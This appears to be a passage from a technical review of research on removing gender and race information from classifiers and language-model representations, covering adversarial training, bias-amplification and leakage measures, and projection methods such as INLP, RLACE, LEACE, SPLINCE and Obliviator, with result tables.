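| COCO, balanced | 3,078 / 3,078 | 53.15% | 52.85% | 63.22% | 10.37 | 42.89 |
| imSitu, all | 14,199 / 10,102 | 68.26% | 56.46% | 76.93% | 20.47 | 40.11 |
| imSitu, balanced | 7,342 / 7,342 | 53.99% | 53.20% | 74.83% | 21.63 | 33.94 |

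Balancing made the labels almost useless for predicting gender, yet amplification barely changed, which is the finding behind the study's title. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unlabelled features, which they could not balance. Suppose a dataset shows as many men as women cooking, but unlabelled children often appear in the cooking scenes. A classifier may learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear with women more often than with men across the whole dataset, the classifier will then predict cooking too often for women.

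Later work supports this explanation. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, found cues to gender throughout COCO, from the average colour of an image to people's pose and position. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, tested the mechanism directly. They took COCO images with and without a sink, 288 for each combination of sink and gender, and set one pixel to a fixed value in some of them. The altered pixel helped to distinguish images with sinks from those without. Among images with sinks, it was more common in those of men, while among the other images it was more common in those of women. A classifier trained on these balanced images learned to use the pixel. In the most skewed version, its accuracy was 75.0% on test images with altered pixels and 54.5% on the same images without them.

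It is less certain that amplification stays constant. The balanced COCO set had only 27% of the original images, which probably explains most of the 10.9-point fall in F1. In controlled experiments with artificial biases, *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) found that amplification varies with a model's accuracy and the amount of training data. Balancing and shrinking a dataset could therefore have opposite effects on amplification that cancel out.

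Balancing reduced model leakage even though amplification stayed constant. On COCO, model leakage fell by 7.2 points, from 70.46% to 63.22%. Amplification did not fall because the leakage expected from the labels fell slightly more, by 7.7 points. On imSitu, model leakage fell by only 2.1 points.

### The adversary and where it was attached

Wang and colleagues then trained the classifier against an adversary, which they call a critic. The two have the same opposing goals as in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments on tweets, and the training again relies on gradient reversal. Wang and colleagues trained the parts in stages:

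1. They trained only the final layer of the classifier on objects or actions until it stopped improving.
2. They trained the adversary to recognise gender, so that its gradients would be useful from the start.
3. They switched on the adversarial loss and trained the whole network in much smaller steps. Each batch gave the adversary equally many men and women.

Wang et al. tried the adversary in three places. ResNet-50 processes an image in successive blocks of convolutional layers, which scan it for visual patterns. In one version, they attached the adversary to the output of the fourth block, and in another, to the output of the fifth and last block, just before the classification layer.

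The remaining version worked on the image itself. An additional network looked at each photograph X_i and produced a mask M_i, which the program multiplied with the pixels to give an altered image X̂_i = M_i · X_i. Both the classifier and the adversary saw only this altered image. The training loss was

Σ [β |X_i − X̂_i| + L(p(X̂_i), Y_i) − λ L_c(c(X̂_i), g_i)]

The first term, weighted by β, penalises changes to the picture, which discourages the network from hiding more than necessary. The second is the loss L of the classifier p on the main task. The third subtracts the loss L_c of the adversary c, weighted by λ, which without a subscript is a weight here and not a leakage. The versions attached to the fourth and fifth blocks used only the last two terms, with the classifier receiving the original image and the adversary receiving the block's output. In the published examples, the mask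 obscured faces, clothing or whole people but left frisbees and benches visible. This mask hides pixels and is computed afresh for every photograph, whereas the weight masks used on text models switch off parts of the model itself and stay the same for every input.

### Results compared with blurring, blacking out and noise

For comparison, Wang and colleagues blurred or blacked out the people before training an ordinary classifier. They blacked out either the face, the area inside the person's outline or the whole rectangle around the person. Outlines were available only for COCO. In the table, "leakage" means model leakage.

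| Method | COCO leakage | COCO amplification | COCO F1 | imSitu leakage | imSitu amplification | imSitu F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 70.46% | 9.93 | 53.75 | 76.93% | 20.47 | 40.11 |
| Face blacked out | 69.53% | 9.29 | 51.81 | 75.69% | 19.78 | 37.29 |
| Person blurred | 68.19% | 8.20 | 50.26 | – | – | – |
| Outline blacked out | 65.72% | 5.96 | 48.72 | – | – | – |
| Rectangle blacked out | 64.00% | 5.29 | 41.81 | 63.14% | 10.08 | 22.75 |
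| Adversary, image | 68.49% | 8.02 | 52.82 | 71.32% | 15.49 | 36.88 |
| Adversary, fourth block | 66.66% | 6.54 | 51.08 | 72.39% | 16.24 | 38.35 |
| Adversary, fifth block | 64.92% | 4.57 | 52.54 | 62.65% | 6.63 | 37.85 |
| Balanced data | 63.22% | 10.37 | 42.89 | 74.83% | 21.63 | 33.94 |
| Balanced data and adversary, fifth block | 54.91% | 2.51 | 38.98 | 57.49% | 4.64 | 30.37 |

The adversary worked best at the fifth block. On COCO, it lowered amplification from 9.93 to 4.57 points and F1 by 1.21 points. On imSitu, it lowered amplification from 20.47 to 6.63 points and F1 by 2.26 points. F1 for most individual objects and actions stayed roughly the same. On balanced COCO data, the adversary lowered F1 by 3.91 points but brought model leakage within five points of chance.

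Blacking out the rectangle around each person removed about as much gender information, but it lowered F1 by 11.9 points on COCO and 17.4 on imSitu. The rectangle also hides whatever the person is holding and, for actions, the body performing them. A probe could still predict gender 13 or 14 points better than chance, presumably from the surroundings.

Wang and colleagues also added random noise to the representation just before the classification layer. More noise hides more gender information but causes more errors, so they could use it as a baseline for a method that uses no information about gender. Only the adversarial versions consistently gave a better trade-off than noise.

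Wang et al. also tested an earlier remedy by Zhao and others, which adjusts a model's predictions to match the gender ratios in the training data. It applies only to models that predict gender along with the objects. It raised amplification slightly for such a model on COCO, from 12.85 points to 13.15, while adversarial training lowered it to 4.81.

### How much gender information remained

Wang and colleagues summarise their results as a 53% to 67% reduction in bias amplification. Later in the paper they call these percentages reductions in "model leakage", but they match only the amplification figures, which fall from 9.93 to 4.57 (54%) and from 20.47 to 6.63 (68%).

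Model leakage on COCO fell only from 70.46% to 64.92%, which removed about a quarter of the excess over the 50% expected from guessing. On imSitu it fell from 76.93% to 62.65%, which removed about half of the excess. Amplification is the right measure for checking whether predictions exaggerate gender patterns, and leakage for checking whether they hide gender. Even with no amplification, a probe would still have predicted gender correctly from the COCO classifier's output about 60% of the time, because objects and gender are related in the data.

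Leakage from hidden layers may be higher still. Wang and colleagues correctly trained new probes instead of trusting the adversary's own score, but these probes saw only the classifier's output scores. The classifier computes those scores from its last hidden layer, so that layer must contain at least as much gender information. Wang and colleagues did not report how much more it contains, and the difference can be large. In the experiment on tweets with several adversaries, described above, Han and colleagues found that a single adversary lowered leakage from the output by almost nine points but leakage from the last hidden layer by only about one.

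Adversarial training also failed to fully remove a simpler attribute in an image experiment. In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, a different group, Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), trained a classifier to sort small images into ten classes while ignoring whether they were in colour or greyscale. In five classes, 95% of the training images were in colour, and in the other five, 95% were in greyscale. After adversarial training, a linear probe on the hidden features still distinguished colour from greyscale with 78.2% accuracy, down from 99.0%. Classification accuracy fell from 88.5% to about 84%, and the bias in the predictions rose.

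They suggest that the network relies on some of the information that adversarial training tries to remove. A network that had seen only colour images, and so had no bias to learn, still produced features from which a probe could distinguish colour from greyscale 82% of the time. Their best method, which did not try to remove colour information, trained separate final classifiers for colour and greyscale images on shared features and added their scores. It reached 92.0% accuracy. These results show that adversarial training can lose accuracy without making predictions fairer. They are not a failed replication of the 2019 gender study, because the forms of adversarial training were different and colour is a much simpler property than gender.

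Meister and colleagues go further and say that removing all gender cues from such datasets is largely infeasible, because recognising objects may depend on some of them.

### Criticism of the leakage measures

Amplification is a single number for all labels together. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, object that it does not show where a model goes wrong, and propose a measure that can be broken down by label and direction. In their example, an older measure by Zhao and others had shown a growing association between men and keyboards. The model actually predicted keyboards too rarely in images of men, and the association grew because it predicted "man" too often in images with keyboards. This confusion cannot arise in the main 2019 experiments, where the classifiers did not predict gender. However, the 2019 measure would also score a classifier as amplifying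 bias if it reversed a stereotype, for example by predicting cooking mostly for men, since that would also make gender easy to predict.

Tokas and colleagues add that the measure counts a rise in bias from 0 to 0.05 the same as one from 0.90 to 0.95, although the first introduces bias into clean data. They instead divide the difference by the sum of the two values, which gives 1 in the first case and about 0.03 in the second. They also consider the original measure too sensitive to the choice of probe, but the 2019 checks found little variation. Their evidence is indirect because they tested an imitation of the original measure that scores probes by the inverse of their loss instead of by accuracy.

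Their own results give reason to question the finding on balanced data. They computed leakage amplification for nine image models on imSitu, and the scores ranged from 0.009 to 0.281 on unbalanced data but only from −0.002 to 0.007 on balanced data. They were not replicating the 2019 study and used a different scale, so these scores cannot be compared with 20.47 and 21.63. Still, such a large drop would be unexpected if balancing made no difference to amplification. In the sink experiment, too, the leakage measure gave zero although the classifier was clearly using the added pixel. The explanation by unlabelled features is therefore better supported than the claim that amplification stays the same.

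### How researchers on text use the study

Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, adapted the measure to programs that caption photographs. They hid words such as "woman" and trained one probe on human captions and another on the program's captions. People use a richer vocabulary, which gives the probe more clues and would otherwise make the program look less biased than it is. They therefore replaced every word in the human captions that the program never used with a neutral token. They also weighted each correct guess by the probe's confidence. By this measure, a captioning method designed to reduce gender bias increased it.

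Researchers who remove gender from text classifiers cite Wang et al. (2019) for several different claims. Han and colleagues, in their work on diverse adversaries, cite it for the claim that information survives adversarial training in both "encodings and prediction outputs". The 2019 results support this claim for outputs, but the evidence on encodings comes from Elazar and Goldberg.

In *Balancing out Bias*, Han and colleagues also cite Wang et al. (2019) for the point that a model can be biased even after balanced training. They attribute this bias to differences in how groups use language, so the image study is only an analogy, since its evidence concerns what appears in photographs. They also partly credit the study for their adversarial baseline, but that baseline was trained on text, so its results do not further test the image classifiers.

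## Projecting gender directions out of a representation: iterative null-space projection (2020)

Unlike adversarial training, projection methods leave the encoder unchanged and apply a fixed linear operation to its representations to remove the part that reveals gender. Researchers first tried this on word embeddings, removing a single direction they chose by hand.

### Removing one direction from word embeddings

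Word embeddings place words with similar uses close together, and they also pick up stereotypes. Bolukbasi and others showed in 2016 that a widely used set of embeddings completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, describe the remedy that Bolukbasi's group proposed. The group took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair, and computed the main direction g of the differences. They then removed this direction from the embedding v of every word that is not gendered by definition:

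v ← v − (v · g) g

Because g has length 1, the dot product v · g measures how far v extends along g. They also adjusted the embeddings of the gendered pairs so that every neutral word was equally close to both words in a pair. For example, "nurse" was then no closer to "she" than to "he".

Gonen and Goldberg found that gender was still easy to recover. They took the 5,000 words that had leaned most towards either gender before the change and trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of them. It predicted the original leaning of the other 4,000 with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% for the unaltered embeddings. Removing one direction barely changes the distances between most words, so "nurse" stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

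The same treatment can also make an occupation classifier less fair. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, trained a recurrent network on Bias in Bios with four versions of its input. They measured fairness by the average absolute true-positive-rate gap over the 28 occupations, and leakage with a linear probe on the network's last hidden layer.

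| Input | Occupation accuracy | Gap | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings | 81.8% | 9.1 points | 86% |
| Gendered words deleted | 80.4% | 7.0 points | 68% |
| Direction removed from neutral words | 80.7% | 11.9 points | 88% |
| Direction removed from all words | 81.7% | 6.9 points | 66% |

About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral. In the ordinary embeddings, their small, irregular gender components obscure the clear signal from words such as "she". Bolukbasi's method removes those components but keeps the signal, so the network can predict gender more easily.

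Prost and colleagues therefore treated gendered words like all the others, which gave "he" and "she" the same embedding. This worked about as well as deleting the words and barely reduced accuracy. But most of the benefit came from merging such pairs. Projection alone, applied to all words, widened the gap to 10.3 points, while merging alone narrowed it to 8.0.

### How the iterative method works

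Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, learned the directions from data instead of choosing them. Their method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), needs a set of representations with gender labels:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender. It computes a weighted sum w · x of the numbers in a representation x and compares it with a threshold.
2. Project every representation onto the null space of w, which consists of all vectors for which the weighted sum is zero.
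3. Train a new classifier on the projected representations and project out its direction as well.
4. Continue until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the more common gender, or until a chosen number of rounds is complete.

If w has length 1, the projection is

Px = x − (w · x) w

If w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), the weighted sum is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2w = (1.2, 1.6) from x leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose weighted sum is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. A second text with the representation (0.2, −1.4) has a weighted sum of −1, so a classifier with its threshold at zero would assign it to the other gender. The projection also maps this text to (0.8, −0.6), so no classifier of any kind can tell the two texts apart from their projected representations.

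A real representation has hundreds of dimensions, and one projection removes only one of them. Other directions usually still predict gender to some degree, so INLP repeats the procedure. On word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds. Accuracy fell to 54.4% when Ravfogel and colleagues removed ten learned directions, but only to 80.7% when they instead removed ten directions taken from pairs such as "woman" and "man".

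To apply INLP to a trained classifier, Ravfogel et al. freeze the encoder, project its representations and retrain only the final linear layer on the main task. To improve fairness, they train the gender classifier in each round on people from a single, randomly chosen occupation, because gender may still be predictable among nurses, for example, even when it cannot be predicted across the whole dataset.

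### Results on biographies and tweets

Ravfogel and colleagues tested three ways of representing the texts in Bias in Bios: word counts, summed FastText word embeddings, and BERT without further training. They left names and pronouns in the texts and ran 100 rounds for word counts, 150 for FastText and 300 for BERT. The gap is the root mean square over occupations.

| Representation | Occupation accuracy, before → after | Gap, before → after |
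|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2% → 80.1% | 20.3 → 12.4 points |
| FastText | 78.1% → 73.0% | 18.4 → 8.9 points |
| BERT | 80.9% → 75.2% | 18.4 → 9.5 points |

INLP roughly halved the gap for FastText and BERT but lowered accuracy by more than five points. The remaining gaps were also less correlated with the share of women in each occupation, with the correlation falling from 0.88 to 0.47 for BERT.

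For word counts, one can see which words the projection affected. The weights of "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her" changed most, as one would hope. "English" and "practices" also ranked near the top, perhaps because they correlated with gender in these biographies.

INLP reduced accuracy more on the dialect tweets when sentiment and race were strongly linked. With balanced data, it narrowed the true-positive-rate gap from 19 to 16 points and lowered accuracy from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones were not, the gap fell from 45 to 15 points, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. The classifier had probably relied partly on dialect to reach 84%, since accuracy before removal rose with the skew.

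### Removing a single direction: RLACE and SAL

Removing 300 of BERT's 768 dimensions is likely to delete more than gender. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, looked for the smallest sufficient projection. Their method, RLACE, is a restricted form of adversarial training:

min over θ, max over P: Σ L(θ · Px_i, z_i)

Here θ contains the weights of a linear gender classifier, z_i is the gender label and L is the loss. The classifier minimises the loss, while the projection P, which can remove only k directions, maximises it. At each step, INLP removes the direction that best predicts gender, whereas RLACE searches for the directions whose removal most increases the loss of the best remaining classifier. The set of such projections is hard to search because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. RLACE therefore allows averages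 during training, which makes the problem much easier to solve.

Ravfogel and colleagues compared RLACE with INLP and with gradient reversal on Bias in Bios. "Frozen" means BERT as released, and "fine-tuned" BERT after training on occupations. Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5% accuracy.

| Model and removal | Leakage | Occupation accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, none | 99.3% | 79.1% | 14.5 points |
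| Frozen, INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% | 13.7 points |
| Frozen, INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% | 9.9 points |
| Frozen, RLACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% | 10.9 points |
| Fine-tuned, none | 96.9% | 85.1% | 12.3 points |
| Fine-tuned, INLP, 100 directions | 53.0% | 85.0% | 11.3 points |
| Fine-tuned, RLACE, 1 direction | 54.6% | 85.1% | 11.7 points |
| Fine-tuned with a linear adversary | 99.2% | 84.9% | 12.4 points |
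| Fine-tuned with a nonlinear adversary | 99.6% | 84.9% | 12.8 points |

On frozen BERT, projecting out one well-chosen direction hid gender from linear probes as well as projecting out 100 INLP directions did, and it lowered accuracy by 0.3 points instead of 7.2. Gradient reversal did not remove the gender information. Its adversaries ended training near chance, as in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, but new probes predicted gender almost perfectly.

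In the fine-tuned models, RLACE cut leakage from 97% almost to the guessing rate, but the error gap narrowed by only 0.6 points. Ravfogel and colleagues write that the relation between leakage and unequal errors "is not clear cut".

Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, found the directions without training a classifier. Their method, spectral attribute removal (SAL), computes the covariance between each number in the representation and the protected attribute. A standard matrix decomposition then ranks directions by how strongly they covary with the attribute, and SAL projects out the highest-ranked ones. Shao and colleagues report that SAL needs relatively little labelled data.

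With two genders there is only one such direction, the difference between the average representation of women and that of men. Suppose it is d = (2, 1) and the best linear classifier has the weights w = (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example. One round of INLP shrinks the difference to (0.8, −0.6), so the averages still differ and a new classifier can use the remaining difference. Projecting out d reduces the difference to zero in one step.

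### LEACE and the condition for defeating linear probes

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average representation. This condition is equivalent to zero covariance between the representation and the attribute.

The proof in one direction is short and assumes a convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression. With a convex loss, a linear probe's average loss on a group is at least as high as its loss on the group's average representation. If men and women have the same average representation, the probe does no better than it would if it received that average for everyone, so it can't beat a constant guess.

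The guarantee applies to the loss, not to accuracy. Suppose a representation is a single number, 0 for all men, −1 for half of the women and +1 for the other half. Both groups average zero, so logistic regression learns nothing. But guessing "woman" for every number above 0.5 and "man" otherwise is right for all the men and half of the women, or 75% of people if the groups are equally large. He, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about rankings in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, and add that the averages are equal only on the data used to compute the projection. They may differ slightly on new texts.

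Many projections make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the representations least, measured by the average squared distance between old and new. It has three steps. It first rescales the data so that every direction varies equally and no two are correlated, then projects out the directions that vary with gender, and finally undoes the rescaling. For two groups, the formula simplifies to

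r(x) = x − [w · (x − m) / (w · d)] d

where m is the average of all representations, d the difference between the two group averages and w the weights of the least-squares gender classifier. SAL measures each text along d and subtracts along d. LEACE measures along w, the direction that best indicates gender, and subtracts along d. In the example, w · d = 2, so a text that scores 2 above the average loses exactly d.

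Belrose and colleagues tested whether making a smaller change helps in practice by removing part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models. They worked from the first layer to the last, because editing one layer alters the input to all later ones. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Removing random directions had no effect. Both methods remove the same linear information, so the extra loss with SAL probably comes from damage to other features.

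On Bias in Bios with frozen BERT, LEACE lowered occupation accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and the gap from 19.8 to 8.4 points. Refitting the occupation classifier on the altered representations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap again to 15.8 points, undoing most of the reduction.

### Keeping what the main task needs

LEACE makes the smallest possible change but takes no account of the main task. If most nurses are women, the direction that separates women from men partly coincides with the one that separates nurses from other people, and removing it harms both predictions. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, added a second condition. Their projection, which they call SPLICE and later papers call SPLINCE, must satisfy

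P Σ_xz = 0 and P Σ_xy = Σ_xy

Σ_xz is the covariance between the representation and gender, and Σ_xy is its covariance with the main-task label. The projection removes Σ_xz completely and leaves Σ_xy unchanged. Among all projections that do both, SPLINCE makes the smallest change. The two sets of directions must be distinct, because no projection can both remove and preserve the same direction.

The extra condition often makes no difference. Holstege and colleagues proved that if one retrains a linear classifier without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), all projections that delete the same directions lead to identical predictions. SAL, LEACE and SPLINCE delete the same directions and differ only in where they move the data, which the retrained classifier can compensate for. The choice between them matters when the final layer stays fixed or is retrained with a penalty.

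They tested SPLINCE with such a penalty on Bias in Bios, using a fine-tuned BERT to distinguish professors from other people. They progressively strengthened the link between being a professor and being male in the training data, and tested on data without the link. The stronger the link in training, the more SPLINCE outperformed SAL and LEACE, both in overall accuracy and in accuracy on the combination of gender and occupation where it was lowest.

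He and colleagues describe a more basic conflict between equalising men's and women's average scores and hiding gender among people with the same occupation. No choice of projection avoids it. Suppose 80% of the men and 20% of the women in a dataset are surgeons, and a score is 1 for surgeons and 0 for everyone else. The men average 0.8 and the women 0.2. To equalise the averages while keeping surgeons one point above non-surgeons of the same gender, a method could lower every man's score by 0.6. Female surgeons would still score 1, but male surgeons would score 0.4, so the score would now reveal a surgeon's gender.

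He and colleagues proved that some such conflict is unavoidable. When gender and occupation are related, a representation that is still linearly useful for predicting occupation cannot have the same average for men and women both overall and within each occupation. This may help explain why gaps remain after erasure, since a true-positive-rate gap compares men and women within one occupation. Their experiments used images. After LEACE, the attribute could still be predicted within task classes for all four encoders they tested on photographs of faces. They proposed a variant of LEACE that equalises the averages within each class and leaves the overall difference in place. For chest X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost after LEACE.

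### Profile texts in place of gender labels

All these methods need to know people's gender, which companies often do not record or may not use. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, replaced the labels with texts in which people describe themselves. Their method, H-SAL, runs SAL with a representation of each person's profile in the place of the gender label:

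Ω = (1/n) Σ x_i h_iᵀ

Here x_i represents the main text and h_i the profile of its author. H-SAL removes the directions in which the two vary together most strongly. A profile can yield many such directions, whereas a gender label yields one. Shao and colleagues removed 50 in their main experiments.

They tested H-SAL on four Stack Exchange forums, where the task was to predict whether users had rated an answer as helpful. They inferred gender from display names using British baby-name records. They averaged the results over BERT and two larger language models.

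| Forum | Gap: none | Gap: SAL with labels | Gap: 50 random directions | Gap: H-SAL | Accuracy: none → H-SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 56.7% → 54.3% |
| Mathematics | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 54.7% → 53.3% |
| Super User | 11.6 | 11.6 | 10.7 | 10.4 | 58.8% → 58.1% |
| English | 9.9 | 9.8 | 11.7 | 9.5 | 54.3% → 52.4% |

These results give little support for using H-SAL on gender. It halved a small gap on one forum and widened a negligible one on another. On Super User, where the gap was largest, removing random directions worked almost as well. The classifiers were barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, so there was little useful information to preserve. H-SAL did much better on users' reputation scores, narrowing that gap on Stack Overflow from 8.6 to 0.3 points. Profiles apparently contain more usable clues to a user's reputation than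 to their gender.

### Editing gender directions inside language models

A large language model can make a decision without a separate classifier, for example by answering whether an applicant should get an interview. Researchers can still project directions out of its hidden layers while it runs. This is a form of steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal representations. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering to erase a concept is a special case of LEACE. The two are the same when the representations average zero and their dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

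Retraining the final layer of such a model is rarely practical, so the choice of projection matters. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models sentence openings such as "the plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each occupation had one score for stereotype, which is high for "plumber", and another for factual gender, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". They wanted to remove the influence of the stereotype and keep that of factual gender. The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" are multiplied when a score rises by one unit, so a factor of 1 means no influence.

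| Model | Projection | Stereotype | Factual gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| Llama 2 7B | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| Llama 2 7B | SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Llama 3 8B | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| Llama 3 8B | SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both projections removed the stereotype's influence and slightly reversed it. SPLINCE kept more of the factual influence than LEACE, but on Llama 2 it made that influence much stronger than in the original model. Holstege and colleagues edited only the last layer, and report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers.

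In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied the idea to hiring. When they added realistic details to the prompts, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to be highly selective, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups, in favour of women and Black applicants. Instructions not to discriminate did not reliably prevent this. In the open models, they used a simple synthetic dataset to find directions for gender and race, then neutralised them during the decision. This usually reduced the differences to less than one percentage point, and they never exceeded 2.5.

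### Where linear protection ends

A nonlinear probe may still find gender after a linear method has removed everything a linear probe could use. On word embeddings treated with INLP, a small neural network predicted gender with 85% accuracy. After RLACE, two kinds of nonlinear classifier exceeded 90%. In the example with men at 0 and women at −1 or +1, squaring the number separates them perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore advise passing the projected representations only to a linear classifier. Belrose and colleagues doubt that any method can block every nonlinear probe without destroying useful information. Researchers have still since tried to hide gender from such probes with a method called Obliviator.

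Even a linear occupation classifier can bring gender information back if it chooses among more than two occupations. Belrose and colleagues credit this observation to a 2023 study by Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell. The classifier computes a linear score for each occupation, but comparing the scores or turning them into probabilities is nonlinear. Suppose the scores for three occupations are −x, 0.5 and x, where x is the single number from the example. The classifier then predicts the first occupation for women at −1, the second for men at 0 and the third for women at +1. A second classifier given only the predicted occupation can identify everyone's gender, although the two groups had the same average representation.

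## Hiding gender from nonlinear probes: Obliviator (2026)

Two groups can have the same average representation and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose each representation consists of two numbers. The women are split evenly between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the men between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so no straight line separates the women from the men, and LEACE would leave these representations unchanged. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, and a nonlinear probe can learn to compute it.

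One possible remedy is to extend the representation with products and other combinations of its entries, then apply a linear method to the result. Kernel versions of RLACE and SAL do this without computing the combinations explicitly, but they protect only against probes that are linear in the same combinations. In *Shielded Representations*, Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) tested the kernel version of RLACE on word embeddings, and a nonlinear probe still predicted gender with 96.2% accuracy.

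### How Obliviator measures dependence

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, compare the whole distribution of women's representations with that of men's. Their method, Obliviator, alters finished representations and needs no access to the encoder. It minimises a measure called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC):

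HSIC = (1/n²) trace(K H L H)

Here n is the number of texts. K contains a similarity score for every pair of representations, L contains one for every pair of gender labels, and H subtracts the averages. For two equally large groups, HSIC is proportional to

D = S(women, women) + S(men, men) − 2 S(women, men)

where S is the average similarity between members of the two groups in brackets. The choice of similarity score matters. With the ordinary dot product, all three averages in the four-point example are zero, so D is zero and the measure misses gender, as a linear probe would. Obliviator uses a score that falls smoothly with distance, from 1 for identical representations towards 0 for distant ones.

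One possible similarity score for two points at distance d is exp(−d²/4). A woman and a man in the example are always at neighbouring corners of a square, so their score is 0.37. Two women are equally likely to be at the same corner, with a score of 1, or at opposite corners, with a score of 0.14, so their average is 0.57. The same holds for two men, so D = 0.57 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.40. With this kind of score, D is zero only if both groups have the same distribution. Deleting the second number would make D zero here, since half of each group would then be at 1 and half at −1.

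### The rounds of training

Minimising HSIC alone would be easy, because a method could give every text the same representation. Obliviator therefore also rewards dependence on things worth keeping. It works in rounds:

1. A small neural network turns the current representation x_i of each text into a new one, z. The program trains the network to minimise HSIC(z, gender) − τ₁ HSIC(z, x) − τ₂ HSIC(z, x_i) − τ₃ HSIC(z, y), where x is the original representation and y the main-task label.
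2. The program looks for functions of z that vary as strongly as possible with x, x_i and y but have zero covariance with gender. It finds them with a standard matrix computation.
3. The values of these functions become the input to the next round, which trains a new network.
4. After each round, new probes measure how well they can predict gender and the main-task label. The rounds continue until gender accuracy is close to that of always guessing the more common gender.

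The supervised version uses all these terms, and for biographies it gives the occupation term four times the weight of the gender term. The unsupervised version leaves out y, so it can preserve occupation only indirectly, through x and x_i. Both versions need gender labels.

The terms for x and x_i are useful even when occupation labels are available. HSIC adds up many separate links between two variables, and training may drop a weak link to occupation to remove gender. The same link can be stronger when measured against the original representation. Step 2 then makes the remaining useful information easier for the next network to keep. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single network without step 2, it never fully removed gender, even with four hidden layers.

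On frozen BERT representations of biographies, the unsupervised version took about eight minutes. Two thirds of that time went into lowering gender accuracy from 60% to the guessing rate.

### Results on tweets

Akbari and colleagues tested each representation with ten probes (three neural networks and seven support vector machines, which can draw curved boundaries) and reported the highest accuracy. With BERT, Obliviator lowered that accuracy to the guessing rate on the biographies and on both tweet tasks. The best earlier method left it 12 to 14 points above the guessing rate on fine-tuned representations and 8 to 12 points above on frozen ones. The comparison included INLP and Adversarial Scrubber.

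A controlled experiment shows how much the loss in main-task accuracy depends on the data. The experiment used the unsupervised version of Obliviator to remove race from DeepMoji representations of the dialect tweets, with sentiment as the main task. In the 80% split, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. In the 50% split, sentiment and dialect were unrelated. The table gives sentiment accuracy as the probes' accuracy on race falls.

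| Split | Before removal | Race accuracy at 75% | Race accuracy at 65% | Race accuracy at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.38% | 75.28% | 74.83% | 74.53% |
| 60% | 75.57% | 74.68% | 72.94% | 69.62% |
| 70% | 74.16% | 73.89% | 68.75% | 62.82% |
| 80% | 72.37% | 70.44% | 64.06% | 57.82% |

Removing most of the race information lowered performance by less than one point on balanced data and by 14.6 points in the 80% split. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of how strongly the representation depends on race. Some loss is also to be expected because sentiment itself is a clue to race in skewed data.

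The last stage of removal made the sentiment predictions less accurate but no fairer. In the 80% split, lowering race accuracy from 65% to 55% reduced sentiment accuracy by another 6.2 points. The true-positive-rate gap, initially 38.2 points, stayed at about 9.2. The difference in how often the classifier predicted each sentiment for the two groups rose from 2.0 to 6.7 points, though it had been 37.5 before any removal.

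### Results on biographies

On Bias in Bios, Obliviator narrowed the true-positive-rate gap from 15.7 to 4.6 points for frozen BERT and from 15.2 to 6.6 points for DeepSeek, a language model with seven billion parameters. The average difference between the shares of women and men assigned to an occupation fell much less, from 2.04 to 1.47 points for BERT and from 2.05 to 1.20 for DeepSeek.

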